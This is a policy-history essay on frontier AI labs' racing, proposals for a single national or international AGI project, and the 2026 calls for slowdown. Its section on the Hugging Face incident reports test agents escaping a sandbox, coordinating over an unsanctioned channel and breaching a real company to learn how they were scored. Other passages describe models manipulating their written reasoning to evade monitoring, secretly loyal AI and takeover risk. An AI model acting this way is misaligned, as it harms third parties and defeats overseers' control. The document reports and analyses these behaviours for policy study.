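For this to work, researchers have to want to work at Anthropic, and many do. 虎嗅's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who moved the other way. Some of them presumably came for the money or the company's prospects. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may also exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered, though he thinks the effect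 is usually good. Recruiting should work best for practices that a rival would rather adopt than lose researchers, which include publishing a report but probably not pausing for six months.

The frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread. OpenAI published its first one three months after Anthropic's, and in 2025 it adopted separate reports on a model's abilities and its safeguards. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", and it said Meta's framework had influenced how it chose which dangers to track. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing a second document to show how its practices fitted the Californian and European rules. These legal requirements may prove the most durable result of the race to the top, because a company can't drop them when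 a rival gets close, as it could a voluntary promise.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because governments were also asking for such policies, most visibly at Seoul, and a lab has its own reasons to want to know whether its model is dangerous. Looser practices can spread in the same way. By 2026 all three labs had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did.

Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite this.

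Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so in his view the industry moves faster in exchange for standards that are still too low. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. This makes the exchange look worse, since Anthropic could apparently have much of the same influence while accelerating the industry less.

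They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If careful engineering and moderate caution can make powerful AI safe, then spreading good practices is worth a lot and some extra speed is tolerable. If the problem needs methods nobody has yet, better reports and stronger filters won't solve it, and the lost time matters more.

In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, so the third lab's good influence would have to cut the danger by more than a quarter just to offset the danger added by its own arrival. The percentages are illustrative, and Anthropic's effect on other labs may well be larger or smaller than that. But the comparison shows why a list of good practices that spread to other labs isn't enough to settle the argument.

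### What restraint cost

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list and Amodei's reply. Calvin included the abandoned pause and about $500 billion in computing deals. He also objected to a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the deals were ordinary business and that the pause policy had needed more flexibility, but he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

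Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had put very strict biological filters on its models, delayed its Mythos model, supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these costs were substantial, though he thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic no choice.

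Anthropic wanted a written promise from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that the Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract. The contract was worth about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but being listed could have cost it much more. Google took advantage of the dispute, signing an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 that gave much broader permission than Anthropic had been willing to give.

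OpenAI had also benefited when Anthropic held back its chatbot in 2022, but OpenAI didn't lose its lead when it paused training for two weeks in 2026. Rivals can do little with two extra weeks, while they can easily sign a contract that another lab has refused. A delay of several months at the frontier is a harder case, and no leading lab has tried one since ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI also decided not to list on the stock market in 2026. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that Altman called a listing unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. OpenAI's decision might count as another sacrifice, but Pejic thought the company faced a lower valuation, which would have been reason enough to wait.

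### The threshold Anthropic met

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, the one for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. A company meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

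A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in one year, because the two ninefold gains multiply.

Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026. Since the July change, it no longer covers steady or slowing progress that would have been much slower without AI. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. A lab that can redefine a threshold as it approaches it could keep moving it out of reach, but four months after the July change, Anthropic announced that it had met this one.

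Anthropic made the announcement in stages, in documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and said it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this assessment uncertain.

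Acting on expectations makes sense, because by the time test scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic's data had also been close to the threshold for months. Zinner reports that METR, which later estimated that progress had roughly doubled, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the unpublished part of Anthropic's August risk report. But outsiders can't easily check a judgement about future models. Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it kept out of METR's public assessment.

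Anthropic didn't halt when the threshold was met. It plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

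Anthropic's remaining promises to delay now matter more, since they concern models at about this level. But they apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safe. OpenAI's public models were roughly level again later that month, so there was no evidence of a clear lead.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of frontier development and did not intend to let Claude design new models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

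The listing documents also show strong competitive pressure against safety commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it, and that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

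## One national or international project: proposals and objections, 2023 to 2026

If no lab will slow down while its rivals keep going, governments could remove the rivals. From 2023 onwards, investors, researchers and a US government commission proposed putting the most advanced AI development into a single project, either for one country and its allies or for the whole world. Several also wanted to ban anyone else from doing the same work. Hassabis had hoped that DeepMind would stay too far ahead for competitors to matter, whereas a government could outlaw them. But fewer people can restrain a project that has no competitors, so much depends on who owns it and who could overrule the owner.

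### A monopoly in the name of safety

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI startups, including Anthropic, described one version in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He called it "The Island". Experts would try to build superintelligence in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. Companies could sell the resulting systems only once they were provably safe.

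Hogarth offered the island as a thought experiment. At the end of the essay, he asked for a practical plan to turn the labs into something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund. He suggested that the leading labs might even merge, and noted that OpenAI had promised to help a careful rival.

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis explained in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* how governments might enforce a worldwide monopoly. A treaty would create the consortium, and its member states would jointly support it. Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, but only carefully vetted researchers would work inside. Everyone else could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, but could not train any model using more than about 10^24 calculations.

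Cloud companies would handle most of the early enforcement. They already measure how much computing their customers use, so governments could order them to stop any training run above the limit. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips. They would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers or countries that broke the rules.

The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove that they were safe. It would then slowly make them more capable and stop whenever it could not prove safety. *Taking control* (2023) adds a worldwide cap on compute, so that the consortium could work on safety without having to race anyone.

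Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. The computing limit would have to fall as researchers learned to build capable models with fewer calculations. Safety research might also advance more slowly in one institution than in many. A network of fewer than ten coordinated labs could keep more variety, but it would be harder to secure. They don't try to show that governments would agree, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans.

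A "CERN for AI" can be a looser arrangement. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries. They would build highly secure chips and data centres together, speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for taking AI well beyond human intelligence. CERN has no legal monopoly on particle physics, but few countries would want to pay for such a large collider alone. Companies are already paying for several frontier labs, so a CERN for AI would be one more competitor unless the leading labs joined it or outside projects were banned.

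### A project led from Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted a single project for nearly the opposite reason. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Its purpose would be to win the race against China and other authoritarian states, with enough of a lead to deal with the dangers.

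Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than outright nationalisation. The labs would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could join. Other countries would receive some of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and the United States would enforce the bargain if necessary.

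He argued that no private company could keep Chinese spies from stealing a model, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He noted that the labs' special governance structures had collapsed the first time they were tested, which fairly describes what happened with OpenAI's board in 2023. He wasn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he trusted startups even less.

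In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*. The commission wanted to win the race, whereas Hogarth and Hausenloy had proposed a monopoly to end it. The two projects might look alike from outside, but their leaders would respond very differently if a safety test showed the need for a six-month delay.

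*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports Aschenbrenner on security, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether this leads to a government takeover. It points out that private companies developed electricity and the government remained a customer, even though tanks and missiles depend on it. That comparison works if AI spreads gradually through the economy, but not if one advance could suddenly decide a war.

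*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the prediction could help make itself true, because if officials come to see AI as a fight for national survival, they will act on that view and other countries will respond. Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen whether people liked it or not. In December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies competing for customers, though his deadline had not yet passed.

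### An Intelsat for AGI

The United States has shared control of a strategic technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to share control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries.

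Intelsat's first agreement started the United States at 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans needed at least some European support. An American company managed the system, and other companies competed to build the satellites. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced the first one and capped the American vote at 40 percent.

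MacAskill adapted this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries could join later. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

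The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of those countries agreed.

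Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, includes a draft treaty that would limit training runs outside the project to 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested about two years earlier. A member could exceed the limit only with permission, and only if inspectors could check that the new model wouldn't do much to automate AI research. Outside countries that respected the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

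The United States would own 52 percent of the project, the other founders 15 percent, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

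The founders' agreement matters because the United States could have a two-thirds majority of the votes alone. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 percent. That would be a two-thirds majority if the treaty counted only voting shares. The country would still need the support of five other founders, but the draft treaty omits this second condition.

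The plan to renegotiate is also less reassuring for AGI than it was for satellites. When the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, it stood to lose only control of a communications network. MacAskill's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, five years could be far too long. The kill switches and divided weights would have to stop the strongest member from taking over in the meantime.

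MacAskill tentatively thought the project was desirable, but he became more hesitant after first writing the proposal because he had come to expect a milder acceleration from AI that improves its own software, and thought ordinary commercial incentives were more likely to solve alignment. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is some evidence against the first reason, though it is still far below the extreme case he had described, in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

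### Whether one project would end the race

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how one project and several projects would affect racing, concentration of power and security against theft. The single project would cover the United States and its allies, and China could still have its own.

A merger would remove most of the rivalry between Western labs, though teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar thought this benefit might be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate labs and competition sometimes improves safety. Since then, some governments have passed safety laws, but the leading labs have made some of their own promises conditional on what their rivals do. Regulating several labs now looks harder than in 2024, which somewhat strengthens the case for a merger.

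Merging American labs could also widen the United States' lead over China by pooling the labs' chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times as much computing power in large AI clusters as China. If three American labs split that computing power equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project could assemble, while a single American project would have five times as much.

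The project could use that lead to work on safety, as Bostrom had suggested. MacAskill would accept faster progress towards AGI in exchange for the ability to stop and start at the dangerous moments. Davidson and Hadshar doubted that leaders would use this ability. A government that had created the project to beat China might find pausing politically harder, however far ahead it was.

China could also respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that racing between the United States and China would probably get worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

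### What a rival state might do

*The Manhattan Trap* examines the most dangerous response, an attack on the project before it is finished. A country can usually deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but superintelligence might make retaliation impossible. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have good reason to strike early, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories.

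The paper considers three ways an American project might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and missing researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no time for safety.

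Better security could make a Chinese attack on the American project more likely. If spies can steal the models, China can keep up and has less reason to attack, but the project gains little. If they can't, China may decide that force is its only remaining option. Concentrating everything at a few secure sites would also make an attack easier.

This reasoning applies to private labs too. Once a company came close to a decisive weapon, China would have to assume that the US government could seize it. But an official project would show US intent more clearly, especially if Congress had announced that the project's purpose was to win.

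*The Manhattan Trap* also explains why a government might accept the danger. Suppose American leaders think their own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, they will go ahead because holding back seems riskier. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would give them a reason to stop, even if some cheating remained possible.

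An international project with China as a full member would remove much of the reason for an attack. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium that would allow this, while MacAskill's plan would let China join later with much less power. He considered a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible.

### Fewer chances of disaster

Several projects could be more dangerous than one even if none of them hurried. Each project that builds AGI runs some risk that its system will be badly misaligned, and one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

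However, the projects wouldn't be fully independent. Frontier labs hire each other's researchers, use similar methods and train on similar data. If the 5 percent mainly reflects doubt about whether a shared method works, all five projects will probably succeed or fail together. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, five projects would be no more dangerous than one.

It also matters whether sound AI systems can contain a bad one. If attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be with engineered diseases, four well-behaved systems might not stop the fifth. They could prevent most disasters if defence is easier, whereas a single project would have no other systems to contain its failure. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when each project has a 5 percent chance of failure.

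| Assumption | 1 project | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| About half the risk comes from a shared flaw | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| All the risk comes from a shared flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Failures are independent, but the other projects contain 80% of them | 5% | 3% | 5% |

The last row ignores cases in which several projects fail at once, so it is a rough estimate of how good the defence would have to be. With five projects, the defence would have to contain about four in five failures to match the safety of a single project.

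The calculation also assumes that a single project would be as careful as each of the five. Five independent projects, each with a 5 percent risk, are about as dangerous as one with a 23 percent risk. A secret government programme racing against China might be that reckless, while a cautious international one might have a risk well below 5 percent.

A single project may still take several risks. If it built five generations of AI, each with an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, its total risk would also be 23 percent. Centralising helps if the project builds fewer dangerous systems and studies each one thoroughly before building the next, but not much if it releases a new model every few months, as the labs do now.

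The same arithmetic can favour several projects. If five independent projects each had a 40 percent chance of discovering a reliable way to align AI, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92 percent. If a single project backed the wrong method, as DeepMind did around 2019, there might be nobody outside it to show that another method worked. But the discovery would protect everyone only if the other projects adopted it, and a company might keep such a valuable method to itself.

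The repeated-risk argument is strong if one bad system could defeat all the others and if failures come mostly from each lab's own mistakes. It is much weaker if all the labs share the same misunderstanding, because a single project would probably share it too.

### Security against theft

Having several labs also raises the risk of theft. If a spy agency has a one-in-three chance of stealing the weights from each of three labs, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 70 percent chance of stealing them from at least one. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for security and closer government protection.

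Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless found the overall effect unclear. A single project would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller labs combined. They thought governments could also require strong security at separate labs, or provide it themselves. They tentatively concluded that centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have both the skill and the strongest motive.

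Both sides of this debate cite the Manhattan Project. Hausenloy and colleagues use it as proof that a huge project can stay secret, since about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that important information still reached the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress and the vice president didn't know about it. So the secrecy worked better against Americans who might have supervised the project than against the Soviet Union, the rival it mattered most to keep out.

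A single project could also largely prevent distillation by not selling access to its best systems. But then the rest of the world couldn't use them, and the project would become much more powerful than everyone else.

### Concentration of power

Even if a single project had well-meaning leaders and a perfectly controlled AI system, everyone else would depend on those leaders' goodwill. Leaders who no longer need anyone's cooperation have less reason to consider other people's interests. Such a powerful position would also attract people who want power, whatever the founders intended.

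Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the labs would remove existing restraints on them. Separate labs have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models at reasonable prices, or customers will go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

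Their greatest worry is a coup. People who seize a government normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems did most of this work, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation. Someone inside the project could also make an AI system secretly loyal to one person, so that it behaved normally until it could help that person take power. Rival developers would have the best chance of discovering this, but a single project would have no rivals in the West.

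Aschenbrenner thought private labs were more dangerous than a government project, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He noted that the US military is already strong enough to seize power, but argued that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent this. He added that nobody thinks the country would be safer if many private companies had nuclear weapons.

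This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence to companies, but a weaker one for a government project. The restraints he describes work partly because people can refuse, and superintelligence could make those people unnecessary. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore argues that the AI system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, which a rushed, secret project would not allow.

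Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small test of how much separate labs help. As an independent company, Anthropic could refuse the military's terms. Inside a government project, its staff could only have objected, disobeyed or resigned. But Google soon accepted broader terms, so having several labs allowed Anthropic to refuse without allowing it to stop the military from making a deal with another lab.

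Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI could become a world government, much like Bostrom's singleton. A private company is the least likely to do so because its own government can monitor it and take it over, while a national project has no such authority above it. The paper therefore favors a coalition of democracies, since the other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

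A well-designed project could include some protections. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and plans for responding to an attempted takeover from inside. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no design that seemed nearly strong enough. They asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became enormously powerful. Musk's co-founders at OpenAI had raised the same doubt about him in 2017.

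### A tentative verdict and some middle designs

Davidson and Hadshar thought it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess was "probably net bad", mainly because of the danger from concentrated power. They expected China to respond by speeding up, and thought governments could make several Western projects reasonably safe and secure.

Whether to centralise also depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over, which Davidson and Hadshar put below 10 percent. Suppose centralising would cut that risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the original takeover risk is 8 percent, centralising removes two points of risk and adds three, which is a net loss. If it is 40 percent, centralising removes ten points and adds three, which is a net gain. People who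 agree about how a single project would work can therefore disagree about whether to build one.

Davidson and Hadshar thought the quality of the arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. One of their designs would centralise only the training and testing of base models, which haven't yet had the further training that makes them useful products. The single project doing this work would have to share models close to its best with many companies, which would finish them and compete for customers. Western developers could no longer race to build the largest base model, and no single company would control how people used the finished models.

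This design is attractive but hard to police. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from further training, so companies could still race at that stage and might create dangerous abilities the project hadn't tested for. The project would also get the best models first, and would need strict supervision to keep it from using them for its own purposes. A government could abolish the duty to share them, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good models to survive.

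The labs could instead stay separate but have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar also suggest making the leading lab sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit its lead without a merger, but narrowing the capability gap could also make the labs hurry.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes two less centralised ideas. In the first, an international project could restrict only the most dangerous abilities, particularly automated AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. In the second, the United States could pause frontier development for one month after AI passed agreed thresholds, while governments drafted treaties. A month would be very short for that, given that Intelsat's members took more than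 two years to agree on permanent rules that only divided control of communications satellites.

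## The labs ask to be slowed down, June to September 2026

By the summer of 2026 no government had merged the labs into a single project, and the labs were competing as hard as before. Between June and September, however, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceX supported slowing AI development. Most asked for restraint that would bind everyone, but promised much less if they had to act alone.

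### June: an option to slow down

Anthropic was the first lab to ask to be slowed down. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark presented evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude was taking over much of the work of building its successors. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

Claude was also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The test favours the models because Anthropic deliberately selected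 bad choices. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A player in a stag hunt would take this position. But Anthropic did not promise to do this, and verification depended on inspection methods that nobody had yet built.

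They acknowledged that such an agreement would be difficult. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, although a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. One lab could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would do little more than change which lab was ahead.

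Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, thought the leader could do more than that. In a post that Willison (2026) republished on 10 June, he suggested that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stay where it was and the leader's advantage would shrink. Anthropic was doing the opposite. But Howard's plan would hold the frontier still only until a rival overtook the leader, which would happen quickly because leads were lasting about three months. The new leader would then have to accept the same rule.

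Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days before the call, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

OpenAI published its own plan on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of the organisation's goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They wrote that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape".

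The first of OpenAI's three main goals in the same document was to build an automated AI researcher, which would speed up development. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment is itself a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it. They expected AI systems to do a significant part of OpenAI's research, alongside people, by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that the previous autumn the company had hoped to have a fully autonomous researcher by then.

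On 1 July Altman described the international body in more detail in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted the United States to lead a forum that would set standards, assess risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. MacAskill had proposed a similar bargain, but Altman's forum would leave the labs separate.

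### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research prototype. The models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems.

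METR investigated in August and concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Early reports had said they were after the test answers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR found that about 1,200 had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

The damage was small, but the agents had cooperated to attack a real company, which nobody had asked them to do. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was unprecedented and marked "an important moment for AI safety".

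The incident also bears on the idea of a single isolated project. Bostrom and Hogarth had both imagined researchers building superintelligence in a facility cut off from the world. OpenAI's test environment was a much weaker barrier, but OpenAI missed the escape and an outsider caught it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openness, so he had other reasons to say this, but the incident supports his claim.

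### What the employees asked for

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma. An early version lists 1,171 signatories, and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, and senior people from Google DeepMind.

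The signatories' one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

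John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that he hoped the petition would still establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate, meaning that each would know that the others knew. In a stag hunt, a lab's willingness to hold back depends on this kind of confidence. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, in a comment on the later copy, warned that slowing down would work only if it were done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

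The US government had already shown that it could restrict access to models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. But the government had few clear rules for these decisions, and delaying a release doesn't stop a lab from using the model to develop the next one.

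In late July, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. In August, he told *TIME* that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps as a company", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

### A scientist's doubts and a resignation

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki gave the fullest technical explanation yet of why a lab might need more time. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that a model can behave well in training and then fail to apply the same values in an unfamiliar situation.

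He described two ways to train a model to behave. Developers can reward good conduct while the model learns to complete tasks, but the good conduct may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, held back from tricking people but broke other limits. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters it has learned about from human writing. If they then train it hard on difficult goals, it may learn to use its good intentions to justify whatever achieves the goal.

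OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

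Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Yet he was also directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw it as "the only way to remain at the frontier", even though he didn't think that greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the research community as a whole.

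On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. It also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

The same day, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. In his account, the old argument for one careful lab gave Anthropic's staff a reason to race.

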